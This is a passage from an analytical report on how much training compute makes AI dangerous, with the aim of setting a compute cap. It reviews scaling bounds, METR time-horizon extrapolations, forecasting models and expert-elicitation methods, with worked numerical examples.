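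Epoch AI thought the bound was probably no more than a few orders of magnitude too high, as long as AI kept developing along the same lines. It corrected for this by shrinking the whole distribution towards 10^25 FLOP, roughly the largest training run at the time:

adjusted exponent = 25 + 5/7 × (original exponent − 25)

The estimate in the worked example falls from 10^35.1 to 10^32.2 FLOP, or to 10^30.3 with the replication's constants. Epoch AI gives no derivation for the fraction 5/7 and seems to have chosen it because it moves the middle of the distribution by a plausible amount.

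The correction changes little at the low compute levels that matter most for a cap. With only the uncertainty in k and s included, and not Epoch AI's separate update for past runs that did not produce transformative AI, the probability that transformative AI requires less than 10^27 FLOP rises from 12% to 15%. The probability that it requires less than 10^24 FLOP falls from 5.6% to 5.0%, because the formula raises every estimate below 10^25 FLOP. The correction therefore makes MIRI's proposed cap look slightly safer, although it was meant to allow for routes to transformative AI that need less compute.

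As a more informative check, Barnett and Besiroglu suggested calculating the bound for noughts and crosses, chess and Go, and comparing it with the compute that programs actually needed to master those games. This would show how loose the bound is for at least a few tasks. They had not tested the method empirically when they published it.

### Whether convincing text requires competence

The bound also depends on the opposite claim, that if nobody can tell a model's output from an expert's, the model must be as competent as the expert. Barnett argues that any lack of competence would leave traces in the output that a judge could use to tell them apart. This is persuasive for software, because a judge can run the code.

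It is weaker for science, because a model that reproduced the distribution of scientific papers perfectly would also produce plausible measurements from experiments that nobody had done. Even the ideal judge could not tell these papers from real ones, since that judge knows only how probable each text is. Readers of Barnett's account also objected that most research requires observing the world, and that the most important papers go beyond anything written before. Barnett largely accepted the point about experiments and said the real target was reliable reasoning over long stretches of text. On novelty, he answered that language models could already write original poetry, which suggests that they learn more than how to copy.

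The slowdown factor weakens the claim further. An ideal judge could tell the model in the worked example from a human after about 400 tokens. The model passes for human over 21,000 tokens only if the judge misses 98% of the evidence. The model may well be competent if the missed evidence is slight oddities in word choice, but if it includes subtle errors of reasoning, the judge is failing to notice that the science is bad.

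### Measuring the slowdown factor

Barnett and Besiroglu described an experiment to measure the slowdown. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it, with rewards for speed and for accurate confidence. Researchers would then compare how much the volunteers read with how much an ideal judge would need. Repeating this with several models would show whether the slowdown factor is constant. Epoch AI said in 2023 that it had no reliable data, and nobody appears to have published such a measurement since.

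Studies of AI detection do not measure the slowdown. In *TURING*, by Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 214 people labelled 500 texts and were right about 59% of the time. Calculating a slowdown from that result would require knowing how much text each person needed to become confident and how far each model's predictions diverged from human writing. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) studied more practised judges, but it used articles of under 1,000 words and made no claim about scientific papers. Post-training also gives chatbots a recognisable style that a judge may spot quickly, so detecting them reveals little about how well the underlying model predicts text.

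Barnett also made a rough estimate of the slowdown from the length over which Chinchilla could reason coherently. If it could do so over the length of a tweet but not of a short blog post, he argued, the slowdown must be at least 10 but below 50. This estimate uses coherence in place of detection, so it assumes the connection between the two that the method is supposed to establish.

The slowdown may not be a constant factor. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, notes that judges who knew they were slow could correct for it, and that people also mistake some evidence for support for the opposite conclusion. A model might write convincingly almost all the time and occasionally make a glaring mistake, like the malformed hands in AI-generated pictures. A judge would then go from unsure to certain in one step, instead of gathering evidence at a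 steady rate. Even knowing the slowdown exactly would only narrow the 80% range from 18 orders of magnitude to 13, because k would still be uncertain.

### Aiming the method at a dangerous task

Automating AI research is the dangerous capability closest to what Barnett and Besiroglu had in mind. To adapt their method, an analyst would need a scaling law fitted to research code and papers. Hoffmann's law describes internet text, and Barnett said he had no data on how models scale with scientific material. The analyst would also have to choose k, the length of work over which a system must stay reliable. The length of a paper may be far too low a value, because even a short paper can take months of reasoning that doesn't appear in its text.

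The method gives no bound on the compute needed for superintelligence, because nobody has a collection of superhuman writing to compare a model with. Text that passes for a human expert's is evidence only of human-level ability.

For help with biological weapons, k could be much smaller. With 2,000-token answers, the original constants and a slowdown of 53 would give 10^28.4 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. But the judge ought to be a specialist who looks for mistakes that would ruin the work. If such a specialist is ten times as perceptive, the requirement rises back to about 10^35 FLOP. Average loss is also a poor guide, because one wrong temperature can spoil a protocol while barely affecting the average over 2,000 tokens.

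An analyst could avoid this problem by measuring success at the task directly. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) at Apple found that, for a fixed ratio of data to parameters, a power law relates training compute to the logarithm of accuracy on several benchmarks. This power law extrapolated better than the usual method of predicting loss from compute and then accuracy from loss, in which the errors compound. An analyst who applied the same approach to tests of laboratory troubleshooting or AI research would need no slowdown factor or theory of imitation, but would still need to know the score at which the capability becomes dangerous.

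## Extrapolating from evaluation results

Cotra and Barnett had to estimate the onset when models could do very little of the work in question. Current models can do a good part of it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that test results are therefore better evidence about the compute requirement than any comparison with the brain. On this view, an analyst should measure what existing models can do, relate that to the compute used to train them, and extrapolate to the dangerous level of capability.

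### Measuring ability in hours

Most of this work uses METR's time horizon, which measures AI ability in human working time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. It then runs an AI agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. For GPT-5 it was 2 hours and 17 minutes.

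From 2019 to 2025, the best models' time horizon doubled about every seven months. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put current growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the same doubling time for METR's update of November 2026 and puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week.

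### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released its model in December 2025. The first milestone in the model is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model locates this milestone as follows:

1. Fit the time horizons of past models against their effective compute.
2. Choose the horizon at which an AI could replace the company's coders.
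3. Read off the effective compute at which the fitted curve reaches that horizon.
4. Repeat the calculation many times, drawing the uncertain inputs from probability distributions.

The rest of the model converts effective compute into dates, using projections of chips, staff and how much AI speeds up research. The effective compute is the useful result for a cap, because automated coding is a large part of automating AI research.

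The required horizon is a guess. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, has wondered whether a horizon of one month at 80% reliability would be enough or whether 100 years would be needed. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he cut his median estimate from three years to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The shape of the curve is also in dispute. The forecasters expect each doubling to need less extra compute than the last. If some future AI outperforms people on tasks of every length, its horizon is infinite, so the curve has to reach infinity at some finite level of compute. METR found that a plain exponential fitted the data up to early 2025 much better than such a hyperbolic curve. Difficulty also appears to rise unevenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed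 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and a trend that includes the easier range may underestimate the compute needed for later progress.

The AI Futures Model uses a single parameter to describe how the difficulty of doublings changes. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* notes that varying this parameter could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

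### How horizons depend on compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derived a relation between the growth of horizons and the growth of compute. They assume that a model's horizon depends on its effective compute, and that researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, so that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute. If experimental compute grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency settles into growth at a proportional rate. Training compute and algorithms, the two components of effective compute, then both grow in proportion to total research compute. Horizons and compute each grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, and in this model that requires a power law:

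horizon ∝ (effective compute)^γ

It follows that horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. If compute grows half as fast, so do horizons.

As a test, they looked at Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open models whose members differ in compute but share algorithms. On logarithmic axes, straight lines with a common slope of γ ≈ 0.454 fitted well over about four orders of magnitude. A tenfold increase in the horizon therefore takes 1/0.454 ≈ 2.2 OOM of compute. The evidence is thin because it covers only two families, many of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the line flattened a little at the top.

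Whitfill and colleagues then applied the relation to OpenAI's own spending plans, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Compared with the plain trend, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80% reliability would arrive about seven years later. These dates are based on the old seven-month doubling time and already look late. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows from a working week to a working month in little more than seven months.

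Their derivation implies that if a cap limited only the size of single training runs, the training compute at which AI becomes dangerous would keep falling, because developers could still use more compute for experiments that improve algorithms. Slowing that fall would require limits on experimental compute as well.

The assumption that experimental compute is the only bottleneck also rules out AI researchers speeding up algorithmic progress by themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that this may have begun, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They infer that AI has made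 progress 1.7 times as fast. The AI Futures Model includes such feedback, but even in its most aggressive version, the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was below 4%. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could replace a company's human researchers and coders, in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. If they are right, the onset will soon fall much faster, although the onset with today's algorithms is unchanged.

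### From a slope to a distribution

The power law makes it possible to work out an onset in FLOP. Suppose that GPT-6 Astra took 10^27 FLOP and has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, one working week. If the dangerous capability needs a horizon of H hours, then with current algorithms

log10(onset) = 27 + log10(H / 40) / γ

Suppose automated coding requires a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. That is 50 times Astra's horizon, and log10(50) ≈ 1.70. With γ = 0.454, the extra compute is 1.70 / 0.454 ≈ 3.7 OOM, so the onset is about 10^30.7 FLOP. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% would raise this estimate.

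If the slope has a standard error of 0.09, the middle 90% of the onset distribution runs from 10^29.8 to 10^32.6 FLOP. This standard error is an assumption, but it is roughly what Whitfill and colleagues' interval for algorithmic progress would imply if the slope were the only source of error. The distribution is lopsided because the slope is in the denominator, so lowering the slope by a given amount adds more compute than raising it by the same amount removes.

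The required horizon is uncertain too. Suppose its logarithm follows a normal distribution with a median of one working year, and that 90% of the probability lies between one month and 12 years. The standard deviation is then 0.656 OOM, and the probability that the onset is no more than t orders of magnitude above Astra is

P(onset ≤ 10^(27 + t)) = Φ((0.454t − 1.70) / √(0.656² + 0.09²t²))

The median stays at 10^30.7 FLOP, but the 90% range widens to span 10^28.3 to 10^34.0, and the 1% quantile is 10^27.4. With uncertainty about the slope alone, the 5% quantile was 10^29.8, so the guess about the required horizon accounts for most of the lower tail.

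The estimates fall further if doublings get easier over time. At the fitted slope, one doubling takes 0.66 orders of magnitude of compute. In the last column of the table, we assume, purely for illustration, that each doubling takes 10% fewer orders of magnitude than the one before.

| Required 50% horizon | Onset if every doubling takes 0.66 OOM | Onset if each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|
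| One working month | 10^28.4 FLOP | 10^28.3 FLOP |
| One working year | 10^30.7 FLOP | 10^30.0 FLOP |
| 100 working years | 10^35.1 FLOP | 10^31.8 FLOP |
| No limit | never reached | 10^33.6 FLOP |

The shape of the curve hardly matters if a month is enough, and matters a great deal if the requirement is decades.

At MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP, the power law gives a horizon of about 1.7 hours with current algorithms, a little less than GPT-5's. The formula gives a probability of about one in 100,000 that the onset lies below that cap. That probability is too small to be believable, because it covers only automated coding and assumes that the power law holds exactly and that no new method produces a sudden jump.

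### Compute and algorithms in a calendar trend

A plot of horizons against release dates cannot show how much of the growth came from compute and how much from algorithms. To separate the two, researchers usually fit horizons against effective compute, as the AI Futures Model does, or compare models that share their algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues did the latter, then subtracted the contribution of compute from the trend over time. They estimated that algorithms had become about 3.5 times as efficient each year, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37 times.

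If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold, a slope of 0.454 implies that horizons grow 3.7-fold a year, but recently they have grown tenfold a year. One explanation is that the true slope is closer to 0.8, which would lower the onset in the worked example from 10^30.7 to 10^29.1 FLOP. Another is that the slope is right and algorithms, including post-training, have been improving about 32-fold a year. In that case, the onset is still 10^30.7 FLOP with current algorithms, but it falls by 1.5 OOM each year as algorithms improve.

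These explanations fit the calendar trend equally well but have different consequences for a cap. 10^24 FLOP would become enough to train a model with a one-year horizon after a little over nine years if the slope is 0.8 and algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, but after four and a half years if the slope is 0.454 and algorithms improve 32-fold a year. The faster growth may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending and developers can no longer scale it as quickly.

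### Models without the time horizon

METR's simpler model leaves out the time horizon because Thomas Kwa, who built the model, thinks the measure is too poorly defined to settle whether each doubling is easier than the last. The model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its main variable is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can automate, which follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of effective compute. Kwa used educated guesses for the inputs. He assumed that AI could automate 25% to 50% of the tasks in January 2026, and that getting from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. The median simulation passes 99% automation in 2032.

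The same inputs can be used to estimate the compute required. On a logistic curve, each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the odds of automation by the same factor. Going from 50% to 99% takes 3 orders of magnitude with the fastest automation, while going from 25% to 99% takes more than 10 with the slowest. The largest known training run at the time used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the onset with the algorithms of January 2026 would lie somewhere between 10^29.7 and 10^37 FLOP.

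A forecast can give a fairly precise date and still leave the amount of compute very uncertain. Kwa assumes that effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year in early 2026. At that rate, it grows by seven orders of magnitude in less than seven years, and faster research shortens that time further.

The same caution applies to an encouraging result from the AI Futures Project, whose three forecasting methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. In August 2026 the project acknowledged that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses" and added two alternatives, one based on the leading company's revenue and one on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the company's programmers. For the uplift method, Kokotajlo used a present speed-up of 2 times, an excess over 1 that doubles every five months, and a required speed-up of 20 times. The excess has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes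 a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. But the present speed-up is uncertain, since a METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2 times and Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. The methods also agree on dates, which would remain similar even with quite large differences in the compute requirement.

### Scores attainable at a given compute

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated test scores directly from compute. They collected results for about 7,000 versions of language models, mostly open ones, on six benchmarks. For each level of pre-training compute (the compute used in the main training run, before post-training), they estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed. An S-shaped curve in log compute fit these scores well.

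Their headline estimates happen to be for 10^24 FLOP, the level of MIRI's cap. The best models trained with that much compute get about 83% on a test of following instructions, 56% on MMLU-Pro (broad professional knowledge), 54% on hard competition mathematics and 42% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions). To find the onset of danger, an analyst would choose a score that indicates danger on a suitable test, then use the curve to find how much compute the best models need to reach it.

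When Zhang and colleagues fitted the curves to older models and checked them against newer ones, four of the six boundaries held steady, but the one for mathematics did not. Between the start and end of the data, the attainable score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the hard mathematics problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. By the six-operations rule, 10^24 FLOP is enough to train a model of that size on about 13 trillion tokens. The 54% figure for mathematics is based on models from different periods, so it probably understates what a developer could now achieve under MIRI's cap.

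This suggests that the training compute at which danger begins may fall quickly for risks that depend on reasoning and more slowly for those that depend on wide knowledge. But the boundary reflects only the training recipes developers have tried, and a better one could exceed it with the same compute.

### What the tests leave out

Benchmarks stop being informative when models can do nearly every task in them. METR warns on its page that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was then using, and few long tasks have measured human times. When METR (2026) introduced the revised suite, it had measured times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the others. METR has responded by building harder tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding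 much longer and more open-ended tasks. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) expresses doubt that this can go on indefinitely and predicts that horizons will lose most of their meaning beyond one month at 80% reliability. One month is well short of the year that Kokotajlo thinks an Automated Coder needs.

Errors in the human times affect the trend in time horizons less than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a slope of 0.454, that moves the onset by 0.8 OOM. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that remains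 untested.

A more serious objection is that the tasks are unlike real work, because they are self-contained and a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks that call for judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from inside AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. If an Automated Coder needs a one-year horizon on real work, and the gap stays 33-fold, the onset in the worked example rises by 3.3 OOM to about 10^34 FLOP. Critics replied that some of the real tasks may be impossible for anyone,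 and that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies.

METR agrees that models do worse on messier tasks, but it has found similar exponential trends in other domains, at different levels. If the gap between tests and real work is constant, it changes the required horizon but not the slope. Naam thinks the gap is widening, which would mean the estimated slope is also too steep. Both corrections raise the estimated onset, so a cautious government would not want to rely on them when choosing a cap.

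The time horizon is a poorer guide to dangers other than automated research. METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks, but the headline figure mixes them with programming tasks, so it does not show how much compute would produce a model capable of dangerous hacking. Laboratory biology is not among the suite's main subjects. An analyst concerned with biological weapons would need to fit a separate curve to tests of laboratory biology and decide separately what level of performance is dangerous.

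## Asking experts where danger begins

Every estimate so far has depended on somebody's judgement. Cotra chose the weights of her anchors, Epoch AI's staff guessed how perceptive human judges are, and Kokotajlo guessed how long a time horizon an Automated Coder needs. Expert elicitation uses judgement openly. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, defines it as formal methods for obtaining experts' judgements and combining them into probabilities.

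Experts may know things that formulas leave out, such as which promising ideas failed at scale or what a laboratory has found but not published. But nobody has been able to practise estimating how much compute makes AI dangerous, because researchers have never measured that threshold and told forecasters how close they were. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree even about how unpredictable sudden jumps in capability are.

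### Correcting ranges that are too narrow

The best-known fault in expert judgement is overconfidence. When people give ranges they are 90% sure of, the truth usually falls outside them much more than 10% of the time.

For a cap, overconfident ranges matter more than an error in the median. Suppose an expert's median estimate of the training compute at which AI becomes dangerous is 10^29 FLOP, with a 90% range from 10^27 to 10^31. If the expert's beliefs follow a bell curve in log10 FLOP, the probability that danger begins at or below 10^25 FLOP is 0.05%. But if this expert's 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time, the same range should be treated as a 50% range, and the probability rises to about 9%. The 1% quantile falls from 10^26.2 to 10^22.1 FLOP, with the median unchanged.

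Three protocols deal with this fault in different ways. In the classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, organisers measure each expert's overconfidence with test questions whose answers they know or soon will. The expert gives a 5%, a 50% and a 95% quantile for each. These quantiles divide the possible answers into four bins, and a well-calibrated expert should find 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values in them. If the expected shares are p₁ to p₄ and the shares observed over N questions are s₁ to s₄, the mismatch is

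2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. A chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom gives it approximately. If, of ten true values, one lies below an expert's range, four in each middle bin and one above, the mismatch is 0.89 and the score is 0.83. If another expert has two values below the range, three and two in the middle bins and three above, the mismatch is 10.6 and the score is only 0.014. Cooke multiplies calibration by a measure of how informative the ranges are, so that experts can't get a high score just by giving enormous ranges. That measure usually varies much less than calibration does, so the better-calibrated expert would still get tens of times as much weight.

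SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, combines experts' judgments through discussion instead of scores. Experts read the same evidence and privately write down their limits, medians and quartiles. A facilitator then plots everyone's curve, asks the people at the extremes to explain their reasoning, and helps the group agree on a distribution that an impartial listener could reasonably hold. This is a good way to bring out knowledge that only one expert has. But a confident speaker can sway the group, and the agreed curve may hide the view of a dissenter who had good reason to expect danger at low compute.

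IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Experts answer privately, discuss one another's anonymous answers, and then answer again, and the organisers average the second answers. To discourage narrow ranges, the organisers ask each expert for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how sure the expert is that the range contains the true value.

Experts choose their own confidence levels, so the organisers have to convert the ranges to a common level. Suppose someone is 60% sure of a range from 10^27 to 10^31 FLOP, with a best guess of 10^29. Stretching the range in proportion to the confidence level, as IDEA's users normally do, gives a 90% range from 10^26 to 10^32. Assuming a bell curve instead gives 10^25.1 to 10^32.9, which lowers the bottom of the range by almost an order of magnitude.

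*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses IDEA to collect expert estimates of how different levels of AI model capability would change the parameters of a risk scenario. The ranges cover an expert's uncertainty within the scenario, but not doubt about whether the scenario is the right one.

### Forecasts close to the question

In January 2023, the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question that comes close to asking where danger begins. In *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%, how many* (2023), forecasters estimate the training compute of the largest run completed before that year. Gross world product (GWP) normally grows by about 3% a year. Few people have answered, and the estimate has changed a lot between readings.

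| Forecasters | Estimate | Range shown |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP | 6.9 × 10^27 to 1.6 × 10^31 (quartiles) |
| 8 | 5.5 × 10^30 FLOP | 4.1 × 10^28 to 1.1 × 10^39 |
| 9 | 1.9 × 10^30 FLOP | none |

Between the first two readings, the estimate rose 37-fold and the top of the range rose by almost eight orders of magnitude. One new forecaster can shift the results of so small a group that much, though earlier forecasters may also have changed their minds. When this question had eight forecasters, Metaculus's question on the date of transformative AI had 174. The reading from nine forecasters is the latest that Metaculus shows.

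Asking more people would not make this an estimate of the compute at which AI becomes dangerous. The largest training run before an economic boom may use far more compute than the boom required, and it will use whatever algorithms exist by then. AI could also help people develop biological weapons long before the economy grows by 30% a year.

In one respect, Manifold's *How many FLOPs will go into training the first ASL-3 model?* is closer to the question of where danger begins, because ASL-3 is a level of dangerous capability in Anthropic's safety policy. About six traders on this prediction market gave a combined 56% probability to the answers 3 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. But the first model to reach a capability may use more training compute than the capability requires.

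### Kokotajlo's trillionfold increase

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Kokotajlo reversed the usual question by fixing the amount of compute and asking what people could build with it. He asked whether anyone would have built transformative AI by the end of 2020 if computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016. In that scenario, DeepMind would have trained something with 10^35 FLOP instead of AlphaStar with 10^23.

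He sketched five projects, including a game-playing network the size of a human brain, trained on all 30,000 games in the online shop Steam. In another, researchers simulate evolution on a virtual planet. Cotra estimates that repeating natural evolution would take 10^41 FLOP, so the researchers would have to be a million times as efficient as nature. They could start with large-brained animals and deliberately breed for intelligence, which doesn't happen in natural selection.

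Kokotajlo put the probability that some such project would succeed at 90%, compared with roughly 50% in Cotra's distribution. His own reasoning suggested 99%, but he allowed for other people's judgement and for things he had overlooked. He lowered his estimate to 80% after hearing objections. The weakness of the exercise is that he describes in detail how the compute would be used but not what it would produce.

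A probability at 10^35 FLOP is little help in choosing a cap, since nobody proposes one anywhere near that high. But the form of the question suits a cap well, because a government has to judge what the best developers could do with the compute it permits. Asking Kokotajlo's question at 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP would give a probability at levels where a government might set the cap.

In November 2023, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, Cotra and Kokotajlo spent three hours comparing their forecasts in writing. Their median estimates for when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs were 4 years away for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil.

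Kokotajlo's distribution for the compute requirement was centred a few orders of magnitude below Cotra's. He no longer trusted the comparison with the brain, and he expected a model to gain nearly all the ability it needed from training on short tasks. He guessed that 100 trillion short predictions, followed by 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds each (about 12 days), would be enough. He also doubted that a system able to replace a remote engineer at OpenAI and think ten times as fast would need four orders of magnitude more training compute than GPT-4. If he was right, such a system could be trained with less than about 2 × 10^29 FLOP using the algorithms of 2023.

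Cotra had come to agree that short tasks plus some tinkering were the most likely route. She expected this route to need more scale than Kokotajlo expected, because models were still bad at learning new things from a few examples and at handling strange inputs. Erdil would have accepted roughly Cotra's dates if a model built around compute was right, but he gave only a 50% chance that such a model captured most of what mattered. He had once thought the evolution anchor was a solid upper bound, then noticed he had missed a correction that could have been important, though it turned out not to be.

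If an organiser had asked each expert for a single range, Erdil's doubt about the method would have looked like a belief that AI needs a great deal of compute. An elicitation should ask separately how much compute experts think AI needs and how much they trust the method.

### Inputs that contradicted the forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute gathered a much larger group for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts on existential risk or related fields. They predicted spending on AI training and the pace of algorithmic progress. Hadshar (2023) points out in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that they did not forecast the compute requirement.

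Hadshar put the superforecasters' and experts' predictions into Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, leaving the model's compute requirement unchanged. The model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with the superforecasters' predictions and 65% with the experts'. When asked directly, the superforecasters had given a median of 3.75% and the experts 16%. Cotra's model gave about 35% with the superforecasters' predictions, which also contradicts their direct answer.

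The forecasters may have believed in a much higher compute requirement, but they may equally have doubted that compute was the main obstacle, or that capable AI would transform the economy so fast. The survey defined transformative AI as a rise of more than 15% in world output above its previous peak within a year. Superforecasters gave artificial general intelligence by 2070 a 13% probability, over three times the probability they gave such growth.

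The experts' answers also contradicted one another. Their median probability of growth above 15% was 16% by 2070 but only 10% by 2100, although anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Researchers who ask experts for small probabilities should check for this sort of mistake.

The forecasts of inputs did not do well either. By 2023, the amount of computation a dollar could buy was already outside the 90% interval around the superforecasters' median for 2024. They expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. Hadshar did not analyse the AI specialists' forecasts separately because too few of them had answered these questions. Forecasters have done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found the median forecast mostly right on benchmarks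 related to AI research.

### Surveys about thresholds and harm

The OECD and researchers at Oxford and elsewhere surveyed 166 experts in autumn 2024. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports how far the experts agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statements covered how governments and companies should set thresholds, who should check them and what should happen when a model crosses one. None required the experts to estimate the level of FLOP at which danger begins.

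On average, respondents agreed strongly that nobody should use training compute alone to decide whether a system poses unacceptable risk (1.20). They agreed mildly that it could identify systems needing further scrutiny (0.68). They were close to neutral on whether there should be compute thresholds at all (0.28), and this statement divided them more than any other in the survey. They tended to reject a single compute threshold (−0.53), but 12% answered "I don't know".

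These answers concern thresholds that trigger duties, and respondents might feel differently about a cap under an international agreement. The survey also suggests that the answers depend on who is on the panel. Private-sector respondents slightly opposed using compute to select systems for scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else favoured it (0.79). Companies employ many of the people who know most about training, so a panel can't simply leave them out.

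*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and see the group's replies in between. Assuming business as usual, its 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm over the next five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of risk. That suggests many of them expect some dangerous capability to be within reach soon, but converting a probability of harm by a certain date into FLOP requires further assumptions about spending, algorithms and misuse.

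As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a structured elicitation of onset compute.

### A question experts could answer

One could be run with existing methods. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute showed how much care the wording needs when they asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters about faster AI progress. They defined effective compute in detail, yet some participants still seem to have understood it differently, and on several questions the answers were orders of magnitude apart. A question about the onset might read:

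> Consider all the algorithms, training methods and data that exist anywhere on 31 December 2026, including the outputs of models already trained. What is the smallest amount of training compute, in FLOP and including post-training, that the world's best team could use to produce a system that passes the test below? Allow the team three months to adapt its methods to that amount of compute.

The three months come from METR's definition. Without them, experts would have to guess whether a recipe designed for 10^27 FLOP counts as available at 10^25. The question includes unpublished methods because a cap has to work even for developers who have them. It includes the outputs of existing models because a team under a cap could train a small model on text generated by a larger one.

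If the cap takes effect in 2028, organisers should ask a separate question about how much algorithms will improve before then. Otherwise, experts may each assume a different rate of improvement in their answers. In the tournament, superforecasters expected algorithms to improve by 0.09 to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, while Epoch AI's range was 0.21 to 0.65.

The test has to define one capability. For automated AI research, a system might pass if it completes at least half of 20 secret projects as well as a researcher at a leading laboratory, who would need about a month for each. The system would get no human help and could cost no more to run than the researcher's salary. METR's pilot supports using projects of this length. Experts gave a median chance of 20% that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. When asked to assume AI had beaten people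 at month-long research projects, experts gave 20.5% and superforecasters gave 18%, so the two groups largely agreed about what passing such a test would mean.

For biological weapons, the test could be a trial in which novices attempt harmless laboratory work with or without the model. Here few people are qualified to answer the whole question, since *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* observes that experts rarely know both AI development and the field where the harm would occur. Organisers could divide the work. Biologists would judge what result on the trial indicates dangerous help, and AI researchers would judge how much compute it takes to reach each result:

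P(onset ≤ x) = Σ P(result j is the dangerous one) × P(x FLOP is enough for result j)

As an invented example, suppose biologists assign probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30% to danger beginning at each of three results, ordered from weakest to strongest. If AI researchers put the probability that 10^25 FLOP is enough to reach each result at 40%, 10% and 1%, the total probability that this much compute is dangerous is 0.08 + 0.05 + 0.003, or 13.3%. A minority view among biologists that weak results are already dangerous can therefore account for most of the probability at low compute.

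### Test questions and quantiles

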